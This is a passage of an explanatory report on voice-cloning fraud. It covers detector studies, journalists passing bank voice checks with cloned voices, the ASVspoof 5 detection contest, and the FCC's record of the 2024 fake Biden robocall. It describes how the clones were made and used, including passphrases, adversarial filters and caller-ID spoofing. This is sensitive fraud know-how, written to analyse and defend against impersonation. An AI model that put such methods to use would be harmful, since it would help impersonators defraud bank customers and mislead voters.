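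Another result in the same paper shows that unfamiliar fakes do not always defeat the detector. Without retraining, it had EERs of 3.48% and 4.59% on two English test sets from the 2021 round of ASVspoof, a public contest in detecting fake speech. Hong and colleagues present this as a test of language, but the detector had not trained on the contest's synthesisers either. The contest's fakes are several years older, which may have made them easier to detect.

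Adding background noise with a tenth of the speech's power raised the EER from 0.83% to 16.24%. Training on deliberately degraded audio brought it back down to 2.55%. MP3 and OGG compression made almost no difference, which the team presented as a sign that the detector would work in phone banking. They did not test the much harsher compression that phone networks use.

### Two checks in a row

A bank could require callers to pass both the verifier and the detector. If the two programs made their mistakes independently, the share of clones that got through would be

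share passing both = share the verifier accepts × share the detector misses

For Bert-VITS2, the most successful program, this gives:

- on familiar synthesisers, 0.827 × 0.0083 = 0.7%
- on unfamiliar synthesisers, 0.827 × 0.248 = 20.5%

The second check therefore stops almost every clone of a familiar kind, but lets one in five through when the synthesiser is new.

The two programs' mistakes are probably not independent, because both programs work on the same sound. A very faithful clone probably resembles the customer more closely and contains fewer traces of synthesis, so clones that fool one program would tend to fool the other. A noisy line could have the opposite effect by hiding the traces from the detector while lowering the similarity score. From the two rates alone, the share of clones that fool both programs could be anywhere from 7.5%, if the mistakes overlap as little as possible,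 to 24.8%, if every clone that the detector misses also fools the verifier.

The 20.5% also combines two experiments. The verifier's 82.7% comes from Bert-VITS2's clones, and the team never tested the verifier on the eight unfamiliar synthesisers. Their speech might resemble a real customer's less than Bert-VITS2's does, or it might resemble it more.

The detector also flags genuine customers. If a bank took a million calls and 100 of them were clones made with familiar synthesisers, a detector with its threshold at the EER would flag 99 of the clones and about 8,300 genuine customers. Only one flagged call in 85 would be a clone. The bank could inconvenience fewer customers by loosening the detector, but it would then let more clones through.

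### Journalists who cloned themselves

Reporters have also tried cloned voices on working systems, using their own accounts. In February 2023 Joseph Cox got into his account at Lloyds, a British bank, as he described in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023). He had uploaded five minutes of speech to a free service from ElevenLabs, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*.

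A month later a Guardian journalist did the same with Centrelink, the Australian benefits service. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that the journalist used four minutes of speech and that Nuance, a company owned by Microsoft, supplied the voice check. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the journalist also had to give a customer reference number.

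*Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* describes a similar test that Vahl ran for the BBC at two British banks, Santander and Halifax. An expert made the clone from one of Vahl's radio interviews. It passed both banks' checks when played through studio speakers in an office, and it worked again when played through an iPad at a kitchen table. Vahl called from the phone number on file, which Santander's system recognised before it prompted for the voice.

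These tests can't give a success rate, since each involved one voice and a reporter whose clone failed would have had less reason to publish. But they were run on real banks' systems, unlike Hong and colleagues' experiment. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) cites security audits in which synthetic speech also got past banks' working systems.

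Some of these logins make a cloner's job easier because the caller always says the same words. Santander's customers say "my voice is my password". Australians who enrol through Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint* page repeat "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. The American investment firm Fidelity instead matches the voice during ordinary conversation with an employee, so a cloner would have to immediately answer unexpected questions in the cloned voice.

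In July 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in Washington that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, and he predicted a "significant impending fraud crisis" (Fortune, 2025). He offered no measurements, though the journalists' tests were already public.

### "One element" of security

Banks and their suppliers reply that nobody relies on the voice alone. Santander told Vahl that voice ID was one part of its security, that it had seen no fraud from using it, and that it was safer than asking customers for things they know. Halifax said much the same. In PLANADVISER's *Businesses Want Cybersecurity to Protect Voice Recordings, per Survey*, TIAA, an American pension provider, says it combines its voice technology with staff who monitor calls for unusual activity.

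The comparison with security questions is fair, because a thief can buy or guess the answers without a cloning program. Kamel and colleagues point out that customers who fail a voice check usually fall back on PINs and security questions, so a bank that simply switched off its voice login might end up less secure.

The argument for layered security is strongest when the other layers don't rely on sound. A detector analyzes the same audio as the verifier, so one very good clone can defeat both. A check on the phone itself fails for different reasons, such as theft. Vahl's test relied heavily on the registered phone number, and a criminal would have needed the unlocked phone to repeat it. But the voice check exists partly to stop a thief who already has the phone. If Bert-VITS2's rate held at a real bank, the voice check would stop about one cloner in six.

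Schwab's *The Evolution of AI Fraud* (2026) makes the bolder claim that deepfakes are "no match" for the American broker's system, which examines the carrier, device, network and background noise as well as the voice. Schwab publishes no error rates to support this, and Hong and colleagues' results on unfamiliar synthesisers are a reason to ask for them.

Schwab and Fidelity both stress that they store an encrypted voiceprint, not a recording. Fidelity adds that nobody can duplicate the voiceprint or use it elsewhere. That protects customers if someone steals the bank's files, but not against a clone made from a radio interview, as Vahl's was.

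The other layers may weaken too. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) warns that fraudsters can now imitate a customer's typing pace as well as their voice.

### What had changed by late 2026

Regulators have mostly discouraged voice logins without banning them. After the Vice test and a similar one by a Wall Street Journal reporter, Senator Sherrod Brown, then chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, questioned six large American banks about voice logins, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics by chair of Senate banking*. In October 2024 New York's financial regulator sent the firms it supervises a letter that, as summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), encouraged them to avoid voice and video checks because deepfakes can imitate both. Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services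 Issues Industry Letter on Cybersecurity* (2024) notes that the letter imposed no new requirements. However, an existing rule required firms to ask for more than one proof of identity from November 2025.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain the clearest ban on voice comparison, but they cover only people logging in to government information systems, so private banks can ignore the ban. In Europe, Jakimenko (2026) complains in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks* that the EU's AI Act has a "gaping hole" where rules on identity verification should be.

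Japan took a different approach and ordered securities firms to require passkeys by 1 July 2026. Passkeys are cryptographic keys held on a customer's own device, so there is no voice or face for a forger to copy. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren described the rule in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) and urged the American brokers' regulator to follow it. They wrote that Schwab and Citi supported only insecure methods of multi-factor login. The letter is about fraudulent account transfers and doesn't mention voice logins, but passkeys would make voice logins unnecessary for customers who manage their accounts online.

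Companies did not generally abandon voice login. Amazon closed its caller-recognition service, Connect Voice ID, on 20 May 2026. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant who blamed poor investment and lack of expertise, not cloning. ValidSoft, a competitor, reports that Microsoft also announced the end of Nuance's voice-matching product, Gatekeeper. But TIAA, Transamerica, Fidelity, Schwab and Empower were still using voice tools in 2026, according to PLANADVISER. AIB was still phasing in its system, and Piedmont Advantage Credit Union announced a new one for the start of the year in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!*

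Amazon's closure also showed that a voiceprint can outlast the service that collected it. Businesses that had enrolled their callers with Amazon could transfer the data to Pindrop, another voice-security company, so a caller who had agreed to a voice check by one company could then have a voiceprint at a second.

According to its *Privacy notice* (2026), the Australian Taxation Office may keep a voiceprint after a customer asks for it to be deleted, anonymise it and use it in fraud investigations for up to 18 months. The office normally asks for consent before creating a voiceprint, but it creates some without it to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. That exception makes sense because impostors are unlikely to consent.

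Suppliers have responded to cloning by checking calls for longer. McConvey (2026), in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations*, reports that Pindrop, Netarx and Onecom now look for signs of fraud throughout a call. More speech gives a detector more evidence, so a clone that passes in the first few seconds may still be caught later. The gain will be smaller if that kind of synthesiser is new to the detector, because a longer call mostly adds more of the same unfamiliar sound.

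## ASVspoof 5: a public contest to detect cloned speech

A detector used to protect a phone line will eventually receive speech from a synthesiser its developers did not know about. Since 2015, a group of university and industry researchers has tested how well detectors handle such speech in a series of public contests called ASVspoof. The name combines "automatic speaker verification", the technical term for one-to-one voice matching, with "spoofing", which means presenting cloned, converted or replayed speech to a matching system as if it were live.

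The organisers give every team the same recordings, labelled as genuine or fake, and each team trains a detector on them. The team then runs its detector on unlabelled recordings and sends back a score for each one. The organisers have the labels for these recordings, so they can calculate the errors and rank the teams.

### From synthesis to phone lines

The 2015 contest covered synthetic speech and converted speech, in which software makes a recording of one person sound like another. The 2017 contest covered replay, where an attacker plays a recording of the victim to the system through a loudspeaker. The 2019 contest covered all three and added fakes made by neural networks, as *ASVspoof 2019* (2019) describes. It had one task for synthetic and converted speech and another for replay, and 63 teams took part.

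The 2021 organisers used messier recordings. *ASVspoof 2021* (Yamagishi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that they sent synthetic speech over real telephone and internet-call systems and recorded replays in nine real rooms. They also added a deepfake task without a voice-matching system. In this task, the imagined attacker clones someone's voice from speech on social media and posts the result to blackmail or discredit them. The clips came from more than 100 synthesis methods, and most were compressed in formats such as MP3. Teams got no new training data and had to use the 2019 set. Results on phone lines and deepfakes were still close to those of earlier editions, but replay in real rooms proved hard to detect.

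Before ASVspoof 5, most of the speech in the contest came from about 100 people recorded in an anechoic chamber, under very different conditions from a voicemail or a podcast.

### How contributors made the fakes for the fifth edition

For ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, the organisers took their genuine speech from a large collection of English audiobook readings. It gave them nearly 2,000 volunteer readers, each with their own microphone and room. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, explain how the organisers and outside contributors turned these readings into fakes:

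1. The organisers divided the readers into three groups, A, B and C.
2. One set of contributors built synthesisers from group A's speech. The organisers used the output to train practice detectors.
3. Other contributors built cloning systems from group B's speech, tried their clones on the practice detectors and a practice verifier, and adjusted the systems to fool them better.
4. The same contributors used the adjusted systems to clone readers in group C.

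In earlier editions, the organisers only checked that the fakes could fool a verifier. Letting contributors practise against detectors is closer to what a determined forger would do.

Seven of the 16 kinds of fake in the final test also carried an adversarial filter, a small distortion designed to mislead software. One filter, Malafide, targets detectors, and another, Malacopula, targets verifiers. The organisers then compressed many of the genuine and fake recordings or passed them through a simulated mobile call.

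| Part of the data | Speakers | Genuine clips | Fake clips | Kinds of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development (for tuning) | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Final test, detection | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

No speaker or type of fake appears in more than one part of the dataset, so a detector that learned to recognise only the synthesisers used in training would do badly in the final test.

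The readers had volunteered to make audiobooks, and the contributors cloned several hundred of their voices. The data are now free for anyone to use, but the organisers did not release the tools that made the fakes, according to a separate paper on the database, *ASVspoof 5* (2026).

### Detection alone, and verification that resists fakes

Teams could enter two tracks. In the detection track, software scores how likely a clip is to be genuine, whoever is speaking. In the verification track, called spoofing-robust speaker verification, software receives known recordings of a person and a new clip. It should accept the clip only if that person really spoke it, and reject both other people's real voices and fakes of that person's voice.

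Each track had a closed and an open condition. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the contest's own data, except that they could train speaker verifiers on VoxCeleb2. In the open condition, they could also use outside data and large pretrained speech models, provided that none of it overlapped with the final test. The organisers kept the closed condition because a bigger pretrained model gives a team an advantage that has little to do with its detection method, and because such a model may have been trained on the recordings used to make the fakes.

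### What a mistake costs

Previous contests ranked stand-alone detectors by EER. The organisers dropped it as the main measure because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and because a real operator has to choose a threshold before knowing which recordings are fake. Their replacement puts a price on each mistake. Rejecting genuine speech costs 1, accepting a fake costs 10, and they assume that 5% of recordings are fake. After scaling, the formula is

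cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The 1.9 is the weight of a false rejection relative to a false acceptance, 1/10, times the ratio of genuine to fake recordings, 95/5. A system that accepts everything scores 1, so a detector is useful only if it scores below 1. A detector that rejects 2% of genuine speech and accepts 4% of fakes scores 0.078.

The verification track uses the same idea with three kinds of mistake. The organisers assume that 94.05% of attempts come from the right person, 0.95% from other people and 5% from fakes:

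cost = 1.58 × (share of right speakers rejected) + 0.16 × (share of other people accepted) + 0.84 × (share of fakes accepted)

The organisers rank systems by detection cost, using the threshold that gives each system its lowest cost, which they can find because they have the labels. They also calculate the cost at a threshold fixed in advance, which is closer to what a bank would experience.

### Baselines and winners

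The organisers supplied two reference systems, or baselines, for the closed condition. AASIST, the better one for detection, had been among the strongest designs on data from earlier contests.

| Track and condition | Best baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, closed | cost 0.711, EER 29.12% | cost 0.244, EER 8.61% |
| Detection, open | none | cost 0.075, EER 2.59% |
| Verification, closed | cost 0.574 | cost 0.281 |
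| Verification, open | none | cost 0.076 |

Fifty-three teams took part. *ASVspoof 5* (2026), a fuller analysis of the results by Wang, Delgado and colleagues, shows a weakness that the rankings don't reflect. USTC-KXDIGIT, the team that won the open detection track, had a detection cost of 0.075 at its best threshold but 1.0 at the fixed one, the same as having no detector.

The fixed threshold is meant for scores that are log-likelihood ratios, where each score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the recording would be if it were genuine than if it were fake. Under the contest's error weights, the threshold is −ln(1.9), or −0.64. The winning system's scores all lay between 0 and 1, so every recording cleared the threshold and the system accepted all the fakes. Converting each score *y* to log(*y*/(1 − *y*)) fixed most of the problem, which shows that the detector could tell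 genuine recordings from fakes. But a bank that installed it with the standard threshold would have had no protection, and two other systems in the top five had the same fault.

How hard a fake was to detect had little to do with the age of the program that made it. Under the closed rules, the hardest fakes came from MaryTTS, an old program that joins snippets of real recordings, while those from two of the most modern synthesisers were the easiest. Entries that used pretrained models detected MaryTTS easily and did worst on YourTTS, a program that clones a voice from a short sample. The Malafide filter made fakes much harder to detect under the closed rules, and less so under the open ones. Encodec, which compresses audio with a neural network, made detection harder than ordinary compression did under both sets of rules.

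### How the leading systems work

Nearly all the best open entries have the same basic design. A large speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, trained on huge amounts of unlabelled genuine speech, turns a recording into a detailed numerical description of each moment. A much smaller classifier then turns that description into one score. Teams usually train several such detectors on speech they have degraded with noise, echo and compression, then average the scores.

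*BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Brno University of Technology's entry and shows what each part contributes. The team left the pretrained models unchanged and trained only the part that summarises their output. With wav2vec 2.0 and simple averaging over time, the EER on the development data was 5.09%. A summariser that learned which moments and which layers of the model to weight reduced it to 3.30%. A combination of two pretrained models and a conventional network had an EER of 3.05% on the development data but 9.28% in the final test. The development fakes were also new to the system, so unfamiliar synthesisers alone can't explain the increase. The final test also added the adversarial filters and the compression.

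In the verification track, the leading teams ran a separate speaker verifier and combined its score with the detector's. They put most of their effort into detection, and the top three open entries each used five to twelve detectors but only one verifier.

Simply adding the two scores is risky, because a very good clone can earn such a high score for sounding like the customer that it outweighs the detector's suspicion. Rohdin and colleagues derived a safer rule. If *s* is the verifier's log-likelihood ratio (the right person against somebody else) and *d* is the detector's (genuine against fake), then under the contest's assumptions

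combined score = −ln(0.16 × e^(−*s*) + 0.84 × e^(−*d*))

The weights are the shares of impostors and fakes among the attempts that the system should refuse. If a clone sounds very like the customer, with *s* = 6, but the detector finds it suspicious, with *d* = −3, the formula gives −2.8, well below the acceptance threshold of about −0.46. Simply adding the scores would give +3, which would favour letting the caller in. With the formula, either program can therefore block a call by itself, as long as its scores are properly calibrated.

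### Systems that give three answers

An operator cannot tell from a single combined score why the system refused someone, although a bank would want to treat a wrong voice and a synthetic voice differently. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, trained one network to compare a new recording with the known one and classify the new recording as the right person, another person or a fake. The system combines the network's three outputs into a single accept-or-refuse score, and the operator can change the assumed share of fakes without retraining the network.

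On SpoofCeleb, the set of fakes made from VoxCeleb interviews, the three-answer design roughly halved the detection cost compared with the contest's integrated baseline, from 0.238 to 0.130 with one encoder type and from 0.291 to 0.142 with another. On ASVspoof 5 it brought no gain (0.603 against the baseline's 0.588). The fakes that still overlapped with other speech were the MaryTTS clips and most of those with adversarial filters. Switching to a large pretrained front end reduced the cost to 0.451, still about six times the contest winner's. The team trained on only 12,000 pairs of clips, cut to two seconds each and without added noise, so some of the gap probably comes from the training rather than the design.

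Audio language models, chatbots that accept sound as well as text, can give the same three answers and add an explanation. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on a sample of 20,000 pairs from the contest in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*. Without special training, Qwen-Audio got 27.7% right and SALMONN 43.8%, near the one in three expected from guessing. After training on about 1.8 million pairs, both got over 85% right.

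Adding a training objective that rewarded telling speakers apart raised SALMONN's accuracy at that task from 80.5% to 95.5%, but lowered its accuracy at spotting fakes from 96.5% to 21%. A further objective for spotting fakes, plus extra training on the hardest pairs, brought overall accuracy to 89.3%. The final model's cost was 0.19, against 0.31 to 0.41 for three conventional combinations that the team built for comparison. But its EER was worse, at 22% against 13–14%, probably because the probability a chatbot assigns to an answer word makes a poor similarity score.

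The explanations did not improve accuracy. A version that only gave answers got 86.0% right, while two versions trained on the same 90,000 pairs that also gave reasons got 83.9% and 84.7%. Nobody has checked whether the model's decisions are based on the reasons it gives. A bank clerk might find "the breathing is too regular" persuasive even if the model's decision was based on something else.

### Fakes from outside the contest

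Wang and colleagues invited the teams behind the top five open detection entries to run their contest systems on other collections, and four agreed. One collection, In-the-Wild, contains genuine and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians from social networks and video sites, so it comes closest to the voices in an index of public figures.

| Test data | EER of the four systems |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 (a sample) | 3.3–4.3% |
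| In-the-Wild celebrities and politicians | 6.9–14.7% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| ASVspoof 2021, phone lines | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3–26.6% |

The oldest of these fakes were about nine years old at the time of the contest, and detectors that could handle 2024 synthesisers still misclassified roughly one in nine of them.

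Detectors have done much worse in other tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper from a company that makes detectors, cites a collection of social-media fakes in 14 languages. Eleven academic detectors had EERs between 40% and 50% on it, where 50% is no better than guessing. The paper also cites a test in which researchers played real and fake speech through loudspeakers and recorded it again. Detectors not trained on such recordings had EERs of 38% to 56%.

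Commercial detectors seem to do better, though not perfectly. Deepfake-Eval-2024 tested detectors on fakes that circulated online during 2024. Open-source audio detectors lost about 48% of their AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A detector that started near the maximum of 1 would fall to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The best of eight commercial audio detectors classified 89% of clips correctly, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) also notes that no commercial system reached 90%.

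A second Neural Defend paper, *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), describes a test on recent cloned voices by Podonos, a company that evaluates speech systems. Nine of the 11 publicly downloadable detectors were between 48% and 63% accurate, and one of those nine labelled every clip fake. Neural Defend has an interest in free detectors looking bad, but the academic results are similar.

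Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, tested a detector on speech from synthesisers that included two commercial voice services, ElevenLabs and Finevoice. The detector had a pretrained front end and had been trained on about a dozen public collections, including ASVspoof 5. They generated many clips with each synthesiser, recorded the detector's confidence that each clip was genuine, and calculated an upper bound on the share of fakes it would miss. They then trained the detector on a tenth of the clips from each synthesiser and repeated the calculation on the rest.

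| Synthesiser | Upper bound on missed fakes | After training on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Vosk | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| Silero | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| CosyVoice | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| F5-TTS | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ElevenLabs | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| Finevoice | 14.5% | 7.2% |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true miss rates could be far lower. The safety margin in the calculation varies between synthesisers, so the table doesn't show that ElevenLabs is harder to catch than Finevoice. The margin is the same within each row, so figures in a row can be compared, and training on a synthesiser's output helped every time. In a separate test on cloned voices, the bound averaged 1.5% for XTTS, which had some of its output in the training data, and 41.7% for F5-TTS.

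### Why unfamiliar synthesisers get through

In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the EER rose from 0.83% to 24.84% on unfamiliar synthesisers, which they attributed to traces peculiar to the programs in the training data. Rohdin and colleagues' plot of how their detector grouped recordings was consistent with this. Three development synthesisers that shared components with training ones stood clearly apart from genuine speech, but a program that joins snippets of real speech did not. That program had no relative in the training data, and its output is made of real human sound.

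Neural Defend's second paper blames old training data, since most free detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes predate cloning from a few seconds of speech. That is probably right for those detectors, but it does not explain why systems trained on ASVspoof 5 did poorly on fakes from 2015. Wang and colleagues also trained a single detector on various mixtures of the 2015, 2019 and 2024 data and tested it on 14 collections. The best mixture had an average error of 11.0%, barely better than the 11.7% from the 2024 data alone, and its error ranged from 1.6% to 25.9% across collections.

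*What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites work attributing much of the apparent progress in detection to shortcut learning, in which a detector relies on accidental differences between the genuine and fake clips in a collection, such as background hiss that appears only in the genuine ones. The detector then fails on recordings without those differences. ASVspoof 5's genuine speech is all read aloud from books, in English, so a detector trained on it could easily fail in this way on an interview, a shouted speech or another language.

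Genuine speech is also becoming more like fake speech. Neural compression rebuilds a voice using much the same techniques as a synthesiser, and Wang and colleagues expect noise-removal software to leave similar traces. If phones and meeting software widely adopt these tools, a detector that looks for signs of neural processing will flag ordinary callers as fake. The organisers acknowledge that the definition of a fake needs rethinking.

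### One hundred thousand phone calls

Even a detector that kept its error rate on new fakes would raise mostly false alarms if fakes were rare, as in the earlier example of a million calls to a bank. To weigh those alarms against the fakes caught, suppose that a bank receives 100,000 calls, 100 of them fake, and its detector is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It catches 95 of the fakes. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 genuine calls, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

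95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9%

Staff who investigated every alarm would find about 53 genuine customers for each fraudster. With the contest winner's 2.59% error rate, fraudsters would still account for only 3.6% of alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to catch the same 95 fakes while flagging fewer than one genuine call in 1,000.

The contest assumes that 5% of recordings are fake, which partly explains why its figures look better. With 5,000 fakes in the 100,000 calls, the same detector would catch 4,750 and also flag 4,750 genuine calls, so half of its alarms would be right. When Tan and colleagues lowered the assumed share of fakes from 5% to 0.5% for their own system, its cost rose from about 0.6 to 0.92, close to the 1.0 of a system that accepts every recording. Adjusting the system for the new share reduced the cost only to 0.86.

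Whether the bank should use the detector depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a successful fake. Under the contest's cost settings, letting all 100 fakes through costs 1,000. Refusing every flagged call costs about five times as much, with 4,995 for the genuine customers turned away and 50 for the five fakes the detector misses. The detector is worth using only if a successful fake costs the bank more than about 53 times as much as a false alarm. That is quite likely if the bank responds to a flagged call by calling the customer back on the registered number, but unlikely if it locks the customer out.

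A newsroom checking a leaked recording of a minister, by contrast, examines few clips and already has reasons to doubt them. If half of such clips were fake, 95% of the alarms from a detector with a 5% error rate would be correct. At the 40% error rates that academic detectors showed on social-media fakes, only 60% would be. Listening carefully would not be reliable either, since people correctly labelled only 71% of fakes and 64% of genuine clips in Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). Unlike the contest's detectors, the newsroom has hours of genuine recordings of the minister to compare with the clip.

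## The fake Biden call of January 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters in the state received an automated phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The message urged them to save their vote for the November election. Biden had not recorded it. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a magician to clone the voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, subpoenaed the people involved, so the record of what they did is unusually detailed.

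### An hour of calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the decision that fined Kramer, contains a timetable:

1. On Friday, 19 January, Kramer asked a company called Voice Broadcasting to send out a recorded message on Sunday night, probably in the range of 25,000 calls.
2. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed his script to the magician. He had put in "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's, to get people's attention.
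3. At 10:13 the magician sent back two versions of the recording, made with ElevenLabs's software. Kramer's father paid the $150 fee.
4. Kramer sent Voice Broadcasting the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and, on Sunday, the phone number that recipients should see.
5. The calls began at about 6:15 on Sunday evening and ended at 7:12.

The magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that making the recording took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, as Tuquero reported in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (2024).

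The company whose equipment placed the calls reported 9,581 of them in answer to a subpoena, which makes this the most reliable figure. Kramer told investigators that he had sent the message to 5,000 people, and some later accounts put the number in the tens of thousands. Fewer than 9,581 people may have listened to the message, since that is the number of calls placed.

Kramer also disguised where the calls came from. In telephone law, "spoofing" means sending a false caller ID, the name or number that appears on the recipient's phone. Kramer chose the mobile number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, whom the FCC did not name. The former chair was treasurer of a committee urging Democrats to write in Biden's name, since he was not on the ballot. Kramer found the number in the committee's federal filings. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to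 answer a call from their own state.

Because the number was real, people who called it back reached the treasurer, who knew nothing about the message. The first call came at about 6:17 p.m., and ten more had come in by 8 p.m. When the treasurer returned one of them, a woman said that President Biden had phoned her. The treasurer spent that evening and the next day correcting the message, and reported it to the state attorney general on Monday morning.

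Phone records then led investigators to Kramer. An industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom had put many of the fake Biden calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corp., and Life's answer to a subpoena, dated 7 February, named Voice Broadcasting and its client Kramer. Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace the call. Carpenter went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted his part three days later.

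Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI in politics. As NHPR reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025), he had worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. The campaign denied any involvement, and Kramer told an interviewer that the campaign had not known what he was doing.

### Three questions about one recording

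Investigators can ask whether a voice resembles Biden's, whether software generated it, and if so, which program. These questions need different evidence, and in this case some answers were more certain than others.

The FCC relied on reporters' descriptions of the call as evidence that the voice sounded like Biden's. Its order cites NBC, CBS, ABC and CNN, and gives no similarity score from voice-matching software. A score would have added little, because a good clone can often pass for the real speaker, as Hong and colleagues showed in an experiment. The White House's statement that the recording was fake was better evidence that Biden had not made it.

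That statement did not rule out a human impressionist. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the recording and told Fortune (2024) that it was a relatively low-quality AI fake. Pindrop, a voice-security company, reached the same conclusion with its own detector. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan, explained in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (2024) that the software cut the 39-second clip into 155 quarter-second segments and scored each from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the scores fell below the 0.3 threshold and stayed there.

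Publicly available tools did worse. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes running the call through ElevenLabs's classifier, which estimates the likelihood that the company's software made a clip. Tuquero tried the same classifier and three other tools in March.

| Tool | Copy of the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs classifier | From the attorney general | 2% likely to be ElevenLabs's |
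| ElevenLabs classifier | Cleaned by Pindrop | 84% likely to be ElevenLabs's |
| AI or Not | From the attorney general | "Likely human" |
| DeepFake-O-Meter | From the attorney general | 69.7% likely to be AI-generated |
| PlayHT | From the attorney general | Error message |

AI or Not's chief executive blamed noise in the recording for the tool's wrong result. Lyu, whose laboratory runs DeepFake-O-Meter, said that compression can destroy the traces that detectors rely on. Both explanations are plausible, since detectors entered in contests also performed poorly on phone lines.

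To find out which program had made the call, Pindrop computed what it calls a "fakeprint", an embedding of the traces that a synthesiser leaves in speech, and compared it with the fakeprints of 122 synthesisers. Balasubramaniyan gave a 99% likelihood that the program was ElevenLabs "or a TTS [text-to-speech] system using similar components". This search has the same weakness as a search for a speaker who may not be in an index, because it could mistake a program missing from the 122 for the most similar one included. Balasubramaniyan gives no error rate for the method.

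Pindrop supported its answer with the 84% score from ElevenLabs's classifier, but that score depended on Pindrop's cleaning of the audio. A moderator on ElevenLabs's support forum said the classifier could recognise speech generated with the company's tools only in the original file, and investigators had only recordings of phone calls.

Pindrop also found the strongest traces of synthesis in phrases that Biden is unlikely to have said, such as the instruction to press two, and weak traces in "What a bunch of malarkey". The software may have copied Biden better on words he often uses. But the difference may also come from the sounds in each phrase, because Pindrop says that hissing consonants such as *f* and *s* show traces of synthesis especially clearly, and "malarkey" has none. One clip is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

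Carpenter's account removed most of the doubt about which tool made the recording. The FCC cites his account, as reported by NBC, along with Pindrop's analysis. According to an unnamed person quoted by Murphy and colleagues, ElevenLabs had already traced the recording to a user and suspended that user's account. A provider that keeps records of what its customers generate can identify the source of a recording far more directly than an outside laboratory can. ElevenLabs's rules at the time allowed clones of politicians for obvious parody, whereas a blocklist would have rejected Biden's voice before anyone could use it.

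### What listeners can hear

Voters who answered the phone could judge the voice only by listening. Farid later helped measure how well people detect the kind of cloning Carpenter used. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) recorded 220 Americans and copied each voice with ElevenLabs's instant cloning, using just two short recordings per person.

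In the first experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not mention AI. They used a voice-matching encoder to find each speaker's closest match among the others, so that pairs of different people would sound alike. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs of real clips of one person, 83.3% of pairs of a real clip and a clone of that person, and 11.1% of pairs of clips of two similar-sounding people.

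In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

The Biden call lasted 39 seconds, while clips in the experiment averaged about five. People judged longer clips more accurately, so the call should have been easier to judge. Voters also knew Biden's voice, unlike the voices of the study's volunteers. But listeners in the experiment knew that some clips were fake and had heard examples, while a voter answering the phone on a Sunday evening had no such warning.

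Barrington and colleagues also summarise three earlier studies, in which listeners were right 70% to 80% of the time. Those studies used less advanced cloning software, which may explain the better scores, though one of them had only two speakers.

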